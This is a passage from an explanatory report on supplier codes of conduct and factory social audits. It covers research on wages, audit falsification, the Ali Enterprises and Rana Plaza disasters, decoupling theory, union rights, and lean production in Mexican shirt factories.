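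That assumption is doubtful for such different industries, so Harrison and Scorse also made a narrower comparison. They compared foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and shoe factories in the districts where the campaigns had concentrated with similar factories in other districts. Real wages rose 20 to 25% more at the factories in the targeted districts, but skilled workers' pay showed no such effect. If these factories had raised wages simply because they were doing well, skilled workers would probably have benefited too.

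Critics of the campaigns had warned that higher wages would put workers out of work. In the final version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse report that investment and profits fell and that smaller factories became more likely to close, but they found no significant effect on employment. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), explains that although some targeted factories closed, the survivors hired enough people to make up for the lost jobs.

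The earlier version also describes the choice a factory owner faces, using a model that the economists Ashenfelter and Smith published in 1979. An owner who cares only about profit will ignore a minimum wage if

(1 − μ) × S > μ × F

where μ is the probability of being caught, S is the extra profit from underpaying workers, and F is the penalty. Suppose that underpaying workers earns a factory an extra $100,000 a year. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty must be at least $900,000 to make obeying the law worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of $100,000 is enough. Harrison and Scorse argue that firms weigh bad publicity in much the same way, so a campaign can change their behavior by making exposure more likely or more costly.

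The precision of a rule is not a separate factor in this calculation, though it could still matter by making violations easier to detect. The Indonesian data show that an exact rule may achieve little without enforcement. A minimum wage is about as precise as a rule can be, yet in 1995 the average wage for production workers reached the minimum in fewer than 40% of domestically owned factories, compared with about 70% of foreign-owned ones.

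The study cannot separate the effects of codes from those of the campaigns. Nike wrote its first code in the middle of the study period, and Harrison and Scorse say that campaigns forced companies to sign codes, among other things. Factories could have raised pay because of the new codes, because brands pressured them directly, or because their owners feared bad publicity.

### Which factories are missing, and what would have happened anyway

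Most audit data have no comparison group, and buyers do not choose factories for repeat audits at random. Nike was more likely to re-audit its strategic partners (the top-tier suppliers with which it wanted a lasting relationship), factories that made a large share of their output for Nike, and factories in countries with weak legal systems. Strategic partners tended to start with higher scores and the other two groups with lower ones, so Locke and colleagues judged that the biases roughly canceled out.

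That is a reasonable judgment about where the factories started, since the average first score of the re-audited factories was within about a point of the others'. But the two groups may not have improved at the same rate. A strategic partner expects more orders from Nike, so it has more reason to fix its violations. The six-point gain may therefore overstate the improvement at the 458 factories that Nike audited only once.

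Dropping suppliers can also raise a buyer's average score even if no factory has changed. If a buyer has ten suppliers that average 60 and drops two that scored 30, the remaining eight average 67.5. The buyer can report progress, but the workers at the two dropped factories are no better off, and may be worse off if their employer finds a less demanding customer or closes. Stricter vetting of new suppliers has a similar effect, and may explain some of the rise in first-time scores at Nike.

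The data on the Chinese toy factories have the same problem. Five of the original nine were missing from the second round, in some cases because the retailers had changed suppliers or the factories had restructured. The four that remained improved, but if retailers tended to keep the factories that were making progress, the full group would have improved less. By one estimate, the number of toy factories in China also fell during this period, from about 10,000 in 2004 to between 3,500 and 4,000 in 2009, after a scandal over lead paint and a global recession.

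Even complete records of every factory would not show what would have happened without a code. In Guangdong, a shortage of workers might have raised pay and shortened hours anyway, in which case a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the code's effect. The comparison could also understate the effect if buyers were demanding lower prices and faster delivery. Conditions might then have worsened without audits, so audits might have helped even a factory whose grade stayed the same.

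Nearly every large buyer now has a code, so it is hard to find factories without one for comparison. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, instead compared factories under the same code, using data from more than 1,000 factories that supplied Gap Inc. between 2010 and 2019. They used a method called regression discontinuity to compare factories that scored just above a cutoff between two compliance ratings with factories that scored just below it. These factories should be nearly alike apart from the rating, so a later difference between them is probably due to the rating. The comparison can show the effect of a worse rating but not the effect of the code itself, because Gap's code applied to both groups.

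## How much do factory audits miss?

Researchers who use audit data have to assume that auditors recorded what really happened in the factories. Nike's compliance managers had reason to doubt this when suppliers' audit scores rose but the grades local staff gave them fell. Journalists, campaigners and academics have since documented many ways to pass an audit without complying.

### How a factory passes

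The second sets of books that Human Rights Watch describes are not new. In 2005, the Financial Times reported in *Chinese factories accused of faking records* that factory managers in China were becoming skilled at falsifying time cards and payrolls.

Most audits are at least partly announced, which gives managers time to coach workers. In *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017) recount the case of a Walmart packaging supplier whose internal documents reached the campaign group China Labor Watch. The documents contained instructions for adjusting safety records and hiding a "shadow factory," an undeclared site that does some of the work, along with the lies workers should tell about their pay and hours. The group also found forced overtime and fake pay stubs at a Walmart shoe factory. Walmart's auditors had raised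 no concerns about either plant.

Shadow factories escape audits because buyers usually send auditors only to direct suppliers. Auditors told LeBaron and colleagues that many of the most exploited workers officially work for labor agencies or contractors, so they never appear on the factory's books. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), which compiles evidence of deception from India, Malaysia and Myanmar, notes that recruiters may hide abusive practices from the suppliers they serve, so even the factory's own managers may not know about them.

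Private auditors who suspect deception can do little about it. They cannot make an owner unlock a door or a drawer, or protect a worker who speaks out. Factories, meanwhile, have a lot to gain from passing an audit. A person who had obtained SA8000 certification while managing a factory in India told Type Investigations that it nearly guaranteed orders (*The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People*, 2020). SA8000 is a private labor standard that covers safety, wages and other conditions.

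Some preparation for audits is harmless. One brand's auditors wanted a factory's fire extinguisher 36 inches above the ground, and another's wanted it at 32. Many suppliers hire former auditors as consultants, and the advice here was to install two hooks and move the extinguisher between them. Both brands could then record compliance with an exact rule, though workers' safety had not changed. But a factory that can be rearranged for each visit can also hide more serious problems.

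### How common is falsification?

The largest estimate comes from Kuruvilla's team at Cornell University, who obtained confidential data on 40,458 audits in China, India and 11 other countries. In *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, published in The Conversation, the team reports that about 45% of the audits relied on falsified or unreliable information. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half. These figures imply a rate below about 30% in the other countries.

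The unreliable audits recorded shorter workweeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did, so an average of all audits will make conditions look better than they are.

The 45% may include payrolls that were unreliable because a clerk was careless, as well as those that were deliberately falsified. The researchers do not explain in the article how they classified each audit. The figure could also leave out good forgeries that passed as reliable.

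Audits can miss a problem even when nobody has forged anything. ELEVATE, a firm that had conducted more than 10,000 social audits, also surveyed workers through their phones. In Bangladesh, 30% of respondents said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, according to Global Issues' *Social Audit Reforms and the Labor Rights Ruse* (2020). Over the same period, 0.18% of ELEVATE's audits reported inhumane treatment of any kind, including verbal and physical abuse.

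The first percentage is a share of workers and the second is a share of audits, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. But the difference in units can't explain such a wide gap. An audit covers a whole factory, and auditors need to find only one case. Even if all the harassment had happened in a few factories, those factories would have employed at least 30% of the workers surveyed. ELEVATE itself has acknowledged that social audits are not designed to detect harassment or forced labor.

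### Does it matter who inspects?

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied how an audit's results depend on who conducts it. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave them data on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers counted violations of rules that auditors apply the same way everywhere, such as those on child labor, working hours, minimum wages and safety. They left out the right to organize because auditors interpret it differently from country to country. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

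| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (0.3) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more (0.14) |
| The longest-serving member had five years at the firm instead of one | About 20% more |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 6% more (0.35) |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more (almost 0.5) |
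| The supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8% fewer (0.6) |

The figure for experience follows from the study's equation, in which the logarithm of the expected number of violations changes with years of service, T, by

0.07 × T − 0.004 × T²

Going from one year to five multiplies the expected count by about 1.2. Each further year raises it by less, and it stops rising at around nine years. A graduate degree made no significant difference.

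Most workers in these factories are women, and most managers are men. To explain the results on gender, auditors said that the women workers talk more openly to female auditors, while some of the male managers find it harder to open up to women. The data cannot confirm this, but it would explain why mixed teams did at least as well as all-female ones.

Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. This removes the influence of size, industry, location and anything else that stays the same between visits. An auditing firm might, for example, send its most experienced people to large, troubled plants. In a comparison across factories, those auditors would then seem to find more violations because of their experience, even if any team would have found the same ones.

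Changes at a factory between two audits, such as hiring or losing a good manager, could still affect the number of violations reported. The firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes bias less likely, but it did not assign them at random. No one had an independent count of the actual violations, so a team that reports more may be more perceptive or merely fussier. The count of reported violations also gives a missing first-aid kit the same weight as an underage worker.

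Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.15), possibly because factories that keep a second set of books have it ready all year. Reported violations fell with each visit, and the fourth audit found 2.8 fewer than the first. Presumably some factories had fixed their problems and others had learned what to hide, but it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed to the decline.

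The individual effects are modest, though they add up. According to the model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the supplier, would report about 17% fewer violations than a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer, or roughly one fewer at an average factory. But the study measures only differences between teams. A shadow factory that every team misses doesn't affect these numbers, so audits could miss far more than 17% of violations.

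### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. The factory had received SA8000 certification three weeks earlier, on August 20, after an audit that covered fire safety.

Social Accountability International owns the standard but leaves inspections to certification firms, which a related body accredits. The Italian firm RINA issued that certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA never visited the factory and hired a local company, RI&CA, which had no accreditation of its own and was known for an unusually high rate of approvals in Pakistan. The campaign group is not a neutral source, since it has spent years seeking compensation from RINA and others.

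The audit ran from June 22 to July 5 and included ten days on site, according to RINA's statement, quoted in Newsline's *When Foreign Watchdogs Fail*. The statement also cites a finding that the factory had enough fire extinguishers and fire buckets.

After the fire, a federal inquiry described a very different building, with no fire alarms, grids over the windows, and both second-floor exits permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Survivors said managers had threatened to fire them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only when auditors came.

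RINA says that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. That could be true of the exits, which a manager can lock in a minute. It explains the lack of fire alarms less convincingly, and it conflicts with what workers said about audit days. Even if RINA is right, the certificate buyers were meant to rely on was out of date within ten weeks.

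More than four years after the fire, people in Karachi still disagreed about its cause. *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, an article in the newspaper Dawn, quotes a former industry leader who blamed sabotage and a labor advocate who blamed the factory's many safety violations. Even if arson started the fire, it would not explain why so many people could not get out.

The accreditation body later stopped certification firms from subcontracting audits in Pakistan. Survivors' groups and their European allies filed a complaint against RINA in Italy in 2018, but after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

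### What buyers asked auditors to check at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed 1,130 people. Its owner had built it on a former pond for shops and offices, without proper approval, and later added floors. The building was not strong enough for industrial machinery and generators. At least two international firms had audited factories there, but neither had been hired to assess the structure.

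Doorey (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, reconstructs one such audit from court records. Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, bought about half the output of New Wave, a manufacturer with more than 1,600 workers in the building. In 2011 Loblaw hired Bureau Veritas to do a "basic social audit," which covered the retailer's code, local employment and safety law, and industry standards. The factory paid the $1,200 fee. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would also have checked the building's construction and structural integrity, but Loblaw did not order this.

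The auditors found 21 violations at New Wave in 2011 and nine more in 2012. The factory could not produce its license in either year, which the auditors rated at their second-highest level of risk. They also noted that a seventh story was under construction and photographed some of the illegal floors. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on the violations. A week after the collapse, Loblaw's chairman told shareholders that nothing in the audit reports had "suggested a problem," though he acknowledged that the reports did not cover structural integrity.

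The other firm was an Indian affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland, which audited one floor in June 2012. Campaign groups filed a complaint with the German government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the office found no link between the audit and the collapse. The audit had not covered the building's structure, and the office saw no evidence that auditors without engineering training could have recognized the danger.

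That addresses only part of the complaint. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of social audits*, the groups also alleged that the auditors had failed to notice child labor, restrictions on union rights and the disciplining of workers. Social audits ordinarily cover these subjects. The OECD says mediation failed because the two sides' views of social audits differed too much.

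A narrow assignment also protected Bureau Veritas in court. Victims of the collapse sued it and Loblaw, and an Ontario appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2018. According to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*, the court held that the auditor owed the workers no duty to inspect the structure because it had never undertaken to do so. A precisely defined scope can therefore limit an auditor's liability even when the audit omits the greatest danger in the building.

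The two disasters need different remedies. In Karachi, more skeptical auditors might have discovered the dangers, because fire safety was part of their job. At Rana Plaza, even a perfect social audit would not have included a test of the columns. That required a structural inspection, which many brands ordered only under the safety agreement that followed the collapse. The auditors did report a lesser warning, the missing license, and Loblaw could have acted on it.

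### Do audits exist to detect problems or to reassure?

LeBaron and colleagues argue that audits fail to detect problems because detection is not their main purpose. Brands decide which factories auditors visit and how far down the supply chain they go. Auditing firms compete for the brands' business, and the results stay confidential. In their view, even an audit that finds little lets the brand tell investors and customers that it inspects its suppliers, and reduces the pressure on governments to regulate. The director of a British audit firm told the researchers that most audits are "trying to prove that something is not there."

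The researchers based this argument on a survey of 31 suppliers at a Chinese trade fair in 2012, 38 interviews with auditors and companies in North America and London, and observation at industry conferences. Only two interviewees spoke well of audits as a way to improve standards, which is striking because the interviewees included people who sell and buy audits. But the researchers chose the suppliers deliberately instead of at random, and they studied only consumer goods made in China. They also had no data on what individual audits found or missed.

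The interviews support the claim that audits benefit brands even when they detect little, but are weaker evidence that brands want audits to detect little. That motive could explain why Loblaw decided not to order a structural check, but so could the simpler possibility that the company bought the standard audit and gave it little thought.

In *Monitoring the Monitors*, an earlier version of their study, Short and colleagues suggest that buyers rotate auditors, require more training, include women on the teams and stop letting factories pay for audits. LeBaron and colleagues cite the study as an example of how researchers try to improve audits without asking whom the audits serve. The two positions are compatible. Better teams report more violations, but the gains are small compared with the share of audits that Kuruvilla's team considered unreliable.

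Auditing firms also told Short and colleagues that clients could influence who was on a team, but very few tried. LeBaron and colleagues would probably see this as a sign that brands do not want to know more. But nobody had measured these effects before, so the brands may not have known that who was on the team mattered. A better test would be whether they changed their instructions once they knew.

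Larger gains may come from interviewing workers where managers cannot listen. Egels-Zandén's interviewers did this outside the gates of Chinese toy factories, and ELEVATE's phone surveys are a cheaper version. Kuruvilla's team also urges brands to gather information from workers and unions. Workers may exaggerate or fear that someone will trace their answers, but a factory cannot evade these methods just by keeping a second set of payroll records.

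Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) warns that new laws requiring companies to look for abuses in their supply chains, including a European Union directive, could entrench conventional social audits despite their poor record. If regulators accept an audit certificate as proof that a company has looked for abuses, buyers will have little reason to pay for a more thorough inspection.

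## Why can a factory follow detailed rules and still miss their purpose?

Even an honest, thorough audit can show only whether a factory followed the rules, and workers may be no better off if it did. Wijen argues that the harder rule-makers push for compliance, the further they may get from their goal. His 2014 article is about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label for crops and the Marine Stewardship Council's label for fish. He notes that supplier codes are similar but do not put a label on the product.

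### How pressure to comply can defeat a rule

Wijen argues that compliance is difficult in opaque fields, a concept that Kuruvilla and colleagues later applied to factory supply chains. When many causes interact, a manager may overlook the important ones or be unable to tell what a change achieved. Practices also vary from place to place, so a manager who imitates another company may copy the wrong thing. And if outsiders cannot observe a company's behavior, the company can save money by pretending to comply.

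Rule-makers have tools for overcoming these difficulties. Concrete, uniform rules show managers what to focus on and leave little room for interpretation. Strong incentives, such as higher prices or access to customers, make cheating less attractive if someone monitors compliance. Standard training in "best practices" teaches managers how to comply and makes monitoring easier by getting every company to do things the same way. Wijen argues that companies in more opaque fields are more likely to comply only on paper unless rule-makers use all of these tools.

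Detailed rules can get in the way of their purpose. A rule about one visible part of a complicated problem may simply move the harm elsewhere. A uniform rule will suit some places better than others. A company that must use a prescribed method cannot replace it with a better one, even if its managers understand local conditions better than the people who wrote the standard.

Wijen's main example is the ban on child labor in many standards. The ban is easy to state and is meant to protect children from exploitation. But if a poor family depends on its children's work, enforcing the ban lowers the family's income and may make school unaffordable. Small farmers described this risk to a group of African investigative reporters who studied Fairtrade in 2012. The reporters also criticized a requirement that small farmers join cooperatives. It was supposed to strengthen the farmers' position, but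 the reporters believed it made exploitation by local cocoa bosses worse.

Wijen suggests that, in a very poor region, limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling might be better than banning child labor. That rule would be harder to enforce than a ban, which requires auditors to verify each worker's age. Auditors would also have to judge whether the work was light enough and the lessons good enough, and an employer who wanted cheap labor could exploit any leniency.

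Wijen counts standard training among the rigid tools, so his argument complicates the view that audits fail because they only police factories and that capacity building would solve the problem. A course that teaches every factory the same method will fit local conditions no better than a rule requiring that method. His objection applies less to help that starts from a particular factory's problems.

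Wijen supports the argument with examples but does not test it on data, and he limits it to opaque fields. In athletics, by contrast, a strict doping test need not interfere with fair competition. Many factory safety rules are similar because their link to the goal is obvious. An unlocked exit, for example, lets people escape quickly.

### Can rule-makers reduce the trade-off?

Wijen thinks no one can eliminate the trade-off in a highly opaque field, but he proposes ways to reduce it. Rule-makers can look for side effects before they adopt a rule, for example by running simulations. They can also admit only companies that share the standard's goals, train them in those goals and encourage them to learn from one another. Companies that care about the purpose need fewer rules and can have more discretion. Finally, a standard can combine a few universal principles with separate versions for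 different local conditions.

Shared goals may be the hardest of these remedies to apply to factories. Wijen expects companies that adopt a standard under outside pressure to be the most likely to ignore its rules or follow them blindly. Most suppliers face that pressure because their buyers require them to sign a code.

In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) raise two objections to Wijen's argument. First, they think it is confusing to use "decoupling" for two different situations. A company that adopts a rule only on paper is trying to keep its legitimacy, while a company that complies but achieves little has a technical problem. Second, they doubt that goals are fixed enough to measure success against, because people revise their goals as they discover what they can do.

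Their other objection, which matters more for factories, is that the trade-off is too static, because a public promise can change what a company does later. Once managers have publicly committed to a value, critics can hold them to it, so even a company whose code was empty at first may gradually come to do what it said.

In *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen (2015) accepts that companies that adopt a standard only on paper sometimes come to follow it, but he doubts that the gap will ever close completely. In an opaque field, people can interpret the same rule in too many ways, and their interests differ. A company that joined a standard to reach new customers may still resist expensive pollution controls after years of discussion. He answers the conceptual objection by arguing that theorists should help people who have to design rules, and that combining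 different theories helps them do so.

The Chinese toy factories that Egels-Zandén studied fit parts of both accounts. They mostly failed to follow the codes in 2004 but followed them much more closely by 2009, as Haack and Schoeneborn would expect. But they still broke the buyers' limits on working hours, which conflicted with the buyers' own interest in fast delivery.

Wijen and Flowers (2023) later refined the theory in *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness* by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. An issue has behavioral opacity when people have trouble interpreting it or acting on it, and systemic opacity when it is part of a complex, varied and changing situation. Wijen and Flowers argue that rigid standards work for issues that are transparent or only behaviorally opaque, but backfire when the opacity is systemic. A moderately rigid standard works best for issues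 with both kinds. They illustrate this with a fisheries standard and a real estate standard, both of which handled transparent issues well but had limited success with opaque ones.

The width of a fire exit is a transparent issue. Chemical storage may be behaviorally opaque if managers do not understand the dangers, in which case exact instructions should help. Working hours are closer to systemically opaque, because they depend on delivery dates, staffing and how much overtime pay workers need. The theory therefore predicts that a strict limit on hours will cause more trouble than a strict rule on exits.

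### Which conditions improved, and at what cost?

The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI) is an alliance of companies, unions and NGOs whose corporate members ask their suppliers to follow a common code. In 2003 it commissioned the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex to assess the code's effects. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) summarizes the findings, and the *Report on the ETI Impact Assessment 2006* (Institute of Development Studies, 2006) gives the details. The researchers followed the code from 11 companies to 25 worksites, including clothing factories in India and Vietnam and farms in South Africa, Costa Rica and the United Kingdom. They asked managers and workers what had changed since the code was introduced, what had caused each change and whether it was an improvement.

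| Change due at least partly to codes | Worksites (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Better health and safety | 20 |
| Shorter regular or overtime hours | 16 |
| At least the minimum wage for certain workers | 9 |
| More regular employment | 8 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| Higher union membership or a new collective agreement | 0 |

Conditions an inspector can see or count generally improved at more sites than workers' rights did. Codes contributed somewhat to freedom of association at five sites. At two of these, both in Vietnam, union representatives said they had become more active, although the country allowed only unions in a federation controlled by the Communist Party.

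Harsh treatment also continued at many sites, particularly for workers hired through contractors. The exception was Costa Rica, where abuse by supervisors went from common to rare on all three banana farms. The ETI member owned these farms, so it could give the supervisors orders directly, which a buyer normally cannot do. Three farms owned by one company are too few to establish that ownership caused the improvement, but they do show that a code can improve conditions that are hard to inspect.

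The 25 sites were not a representative sample, and some suppliers refused to take part, so the results probably make codes look somewhat better than they were. The researchers also relied on people's memories of what had changed and why. Even some safety improvements were partly for show. At two of the six Vietnamese factories, protective glasses and drinking cups were available only when buyers or auditors visited.

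Other studies found similar patterns. Harvard Business School's *Responsibility and Neglect in Global Production Networks* summarizes research by Bartley and Egels-Zandén, who found that Indonesian export factories whose buyers had codes were more likely than other factories to have adequate fire safety and less likely to pay wages late. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm studied audits of 229 clothing factories by the Fair Wear Foundation, which audits independently of the factories. Harvard Business School's *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?* reports that these factories improved in only some areas between audits, and that the audits probably missed much of the harassment and the discrimination against women and union members.

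The ETI study also tests Wijen's argument more directly, because it found cases in which suppliers followed a rule with results that workers did not want. To make jobs safer for young people, the code set special conditions for employing 16- and 17-year-olds. Rather than meet these conditions, two Vietnamese factories and all three Costa Rican farms stopped hiring people of that age. Many workers and managers objected, saying that these teenagers had no other work or useful activity and that their families needed the income.

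The limits on working hours had mixed results too. Many workers were glad to have more rest and more time with their families. Others, often migrants without children, wanted as many hours as possible and complained about losing pay. The researchers also heard that some suppliers brought in contract workers to cut their regular staff's overtime. Contract workers had some of the worst conditions in the study, so cutting overtime may have moved part of the burden to people with less protection.

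At four of the six Indian factories, managers had set up workers' committees because of codes of conduct. Workers at only one of the four said that communication with management had improved. An auditor could easily confirm that a committee existed, but would find it harder to tell whether managers listened to it.

These cases support the claim that complying with a rule can defeat its purpose, but they do not show that it usually does or that looser wording would have worked better. The safety rules were also strict, and workers at most sites confirmed that accidents had fallen, their health had improved or they felt safer.

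### What auditors found about union rights

In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, Anner (2012) coded all 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association conducted from 2002 to 2010. He distinguishes labor standards, which set outcomes such as a minimum wage, from rights, such as those to organize, bargain and strike, which let workers negotiate outcomes themselves. Of the 14,401 violations in the audits, 40% concerned health and safety, 31% concerned wages, benefits and hours, and only 5% concerned freedom of association.

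Vague rules cannot explain the difference. The FLA's list of specific requirements on freedom of association was longer than its lists for many other subjects and about as long as the one for health and safety. It banned blacklisting, which means sharing the names of union supporters so that no one will hire them. In 2004 auditors reported no cases of blacklisting at any factory in the world, although the US State Department found strong evidence of it that year in export zones in Central America and elsewhere.

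A low count could also mean that factories mostly respected union rights. To check this, Anner compared the average number of violations per factory in each country with two expert ratings of labor rights there. The audit results correlated with the ratings at 0.16 and 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, while the two ratings correlated with each other at 0.63. Both ratings placed Guatemala among the worst countries, but the auditors found no violations of union rights there in the entire period.

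The low correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear. The FLA audited only about 120 factories a year worldwide, so many of the country averages must depend on a few visits. Chance differences between factories would lower the correlations even if the auditors missed nothing.

The FLA's investigations of 19 complaints from outside parties give a second comparison. Freedom of association made up 32% of the violations in these cases, and health and safety only 13%. Workers' representatives and activists tend to raise the issues they care most about, so 32% probably overestimates the true share. More than half the complaints came from Central America and the Caribbean, where international campaigns had a long history, and none came from Vietnam. Still, the investigations confirmed freedom of association violations, which auditors seldom reported.

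A high audit score can also hide differences in workers' freedoms. *The Promise and Perils of Private Voluntary Regulation* (Locke and Romis, 2009) compares two Mexican clothing factories. The same Nike specialists inspected both factories, which scored 87 and 86 out of 100. Workers at one were relatively well paid, kept within legal hours and helped decide the pace of their work. Those at the other worked longer for less pay and had few freedoms.

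### Visibility, cost or power?

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that auditors find what is easy to check. They can measure a doorway in seconds, but efforts to weaken a union are harder to detect. A manager can intimidate the union's members or promote the person most likely to lead it. Anner notes that auditors may need to piece together a long history of such acts to recognize what is happening. A short visit is badly suited to this, especially if workers do not trust the auditor.

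How easily auditors can check a rule explains less about what happened after they found a violation. In 2007 the FLA began returning to factories to see whether they had corrected earlier violations. Anner gives the average correction rates for 2007–2010, which include partial corrections.

| Subject | Violations fully or partly corrected |
|---|---|
| Child labor | 85.5% |
| Health and safety | 79.0% |
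| Harassment or abuse | 72.3% |
| Wages and benefits | 68.3% |
| Discrimination | 65.5% |
| Working hours | 54.8% |
| Freedom of association | 38.5% |

The FLA reported one of the highest rates for harassment and one of the lowest for working hours. If ease of checking determined these rates, the order would be reversed, because hours can be counted. The harassment figure could be inflated, since the FLA had an interest in reporting success and an auditor may find it hard to tell whether harassment has really stopped. The low rate for working hours is more credible, because the FLA had no reason to understate it.

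Cost to the factory could explain some of the differences that ease of checking does not. Suppliers told Barrientos and Smith that pressure on prices and deadlines limited what they could improve, and codes did almost nothing to raise pay to a living wage. But shorter hours can also be expensive, and they were among the most common improvements in the ETI study. One Indian and one Vietnamese factory had added machines to make up for lost production. It costs little to stop insulting workers or to consider women for promotion, yet few sites made these changes. In the lean production study by Distelhorst and co-authors, compliance improved on wages and hours but not on health and safety, which also doesn't fit a simple ranking by visibility or expense.

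Anner favors a third explanation, that companies resist union rights because they fear losing control over their suppliers' costs and operations. Enforcing a safety rule protects a brand's reputation, while enforcing the right to strike may do little for it and could interrupt production. When companies, unions and NGOs negotiated the program that became the FLA, the unions wanted it to press governments that restricted organizing. The companies threatened to leave, and the proposal failed. Companies later supplied most of the FLA's income, and any company that found the FLA too strict could join another program.

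The FLA's remedies are consistent with this explanation. Suppliers caught using child or forced labor could lose their contracts immediately. When suppliers violated union rights, auditors usually recommended a written policy or training, and Anner found no penalties for these violations from 2002 to 2009. Training can help a manager who does not know the law, but it is unlikely to change the behavior of one who is trying to break a union.

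Anner's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights to Organize* (2013) describes a case in which the FLA had evidence of violations and did not act on it. The FLA received two reports on the clothing company Russell Athletic in Honduras. One, by an expert with ties to the International Labour Organization, confirmed that the company had violated workers' right to organize. The FLA accepted the other, which dismissed the claims. The expert had noted that interviews often took place with managers nearby. More than 100 universities later ended their contracts with Russell after a campaign by activists and students.

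Resistance from companies explains the record on unions better than the record on discrimination. The ETI study found that employers gave men and women different jobs and often paid less for the women's jobs, perhaps more because of custom than fear of losing control. Anner's audit data also come from one program with heavy corporate funding, so we cannot tell from them whether a program without such funding would have found or corrected more violations.

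Auditors probably missed many violations because those violations were hard to check, but the lack of penalties better explains why factories corrected so few of the union violations that auditors did find. These problems show that detailed requirements can achieve little when no one with power over the factory wants to enforce them. They do not confirm Wijen's claim that compliance itself can defeat the rules' purpose, because they are mostly failures to carry out the rules.

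Some factories could not have complied fully even if they had wanted to. By 2010, more than half of the workers who made goods for FLA companies were in China and Vietnam, which do not permit independent unions. More detailed rules or better training for managers could not have given those workers the right to form one.

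## Does helping factories comply work better than inspecting them?

A factory's managers may want to follow a rule but break it because they cannot organize the work to fit. In an invented example, a code limits the workweek to 60 hours, and a factory with 50 workers has three weeks to make 18,000 shirts, each of which takes half an hour of labor. The order requires 9,000 hours, or 180 per worker, so everyone works exactly 60 hours a week.

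If the fabric arrives a week late and the buyer does not move the delivery date, the factory has to fit each worker's 180 hours into two weeks, or 90 hours a week. If the managers had found methods that cut the labor in each shirt to 0.4 hours, each worker would need only 144 hours for the order.

| Labor per shirt | Weekly hours, fabric on time | Weekly hours, fabric a week late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 60 | 90 |
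| 0.4 hours | 48 | 72 |

The 60-hour limit is exact, and an auditor can easily check it against honest time records. But meeting it depends on how well the managers run the sewing floor and on whoever controls the fabric and the delivery date. With the old methods, any delay puts the factory over the limit, but with the new ones it can wait about four days for its fabric without exceeding 60 hours.

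The argument for capacity building is that giving factories help to comply, such as training, better production planning or management systems, works better than inspecting them. Buyers also audit the factories they help, so the main studies can show only whether adding help to audits improves compliance, not whether help alone works better than inspection alone.

### Two shirt factories in Mexico

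The two Mexican factories that scored 87 and 86 on Nike's audit both made T-shirts for Nike and other brands, had unions from the same national confederation, and had similar worker turnover. Plant A, near Mexico City, had 487 workers and belonged to a Mexican family. Plant B, in a farming state 2,000 kilometers from Nike's regional office, had 1,100 workers and belonged to a Taiwanese group.

Locke and Romis, who studied the plants in 2005, found that overtime at Plant A was voluntary and stayed within the limit. At Plant B, supervisors decided who had to stay, days with overtime lasted 12 to 15 hours, and several workers reported weeks of more than 60 hours. Nike's auditors had confirmed the long weeks in 2003 and 2004, yet the plant scored 86. Both plants had suggestion boxes. Plant A kept the suggestions anonymous, while Plant B's managers posted them on the shop floor with the workers'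 names.

Locke and Romis attribute much of the difference to how the plants organized their work. Plant A had replaced its production lines with lean manufacturing. Six workers formed a cell that sewed a whole shirt. Each worker could run several machines and checked quality along the way. Every morning the cell and its supervisor agreed on a target. Plant B used lines of ten people who each repeated one operation, and its managers set the targets.

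| | Plant A before lean | Plant A after lean | Plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts per worker per day | 120 | 150 | 80 |
| Average weekly pay | $68 | $86 | $68 |
| Labor cost per shirt | 11 cents | 11 cents | 17 cents |

The last row is pay divided by output, both over a five-day week. (Locke and Romis give 18 cents for Plant B.) Going from 120 shirts a day to 150 cut the labor per shirt by a fifth, the same improvement as in the invented example.

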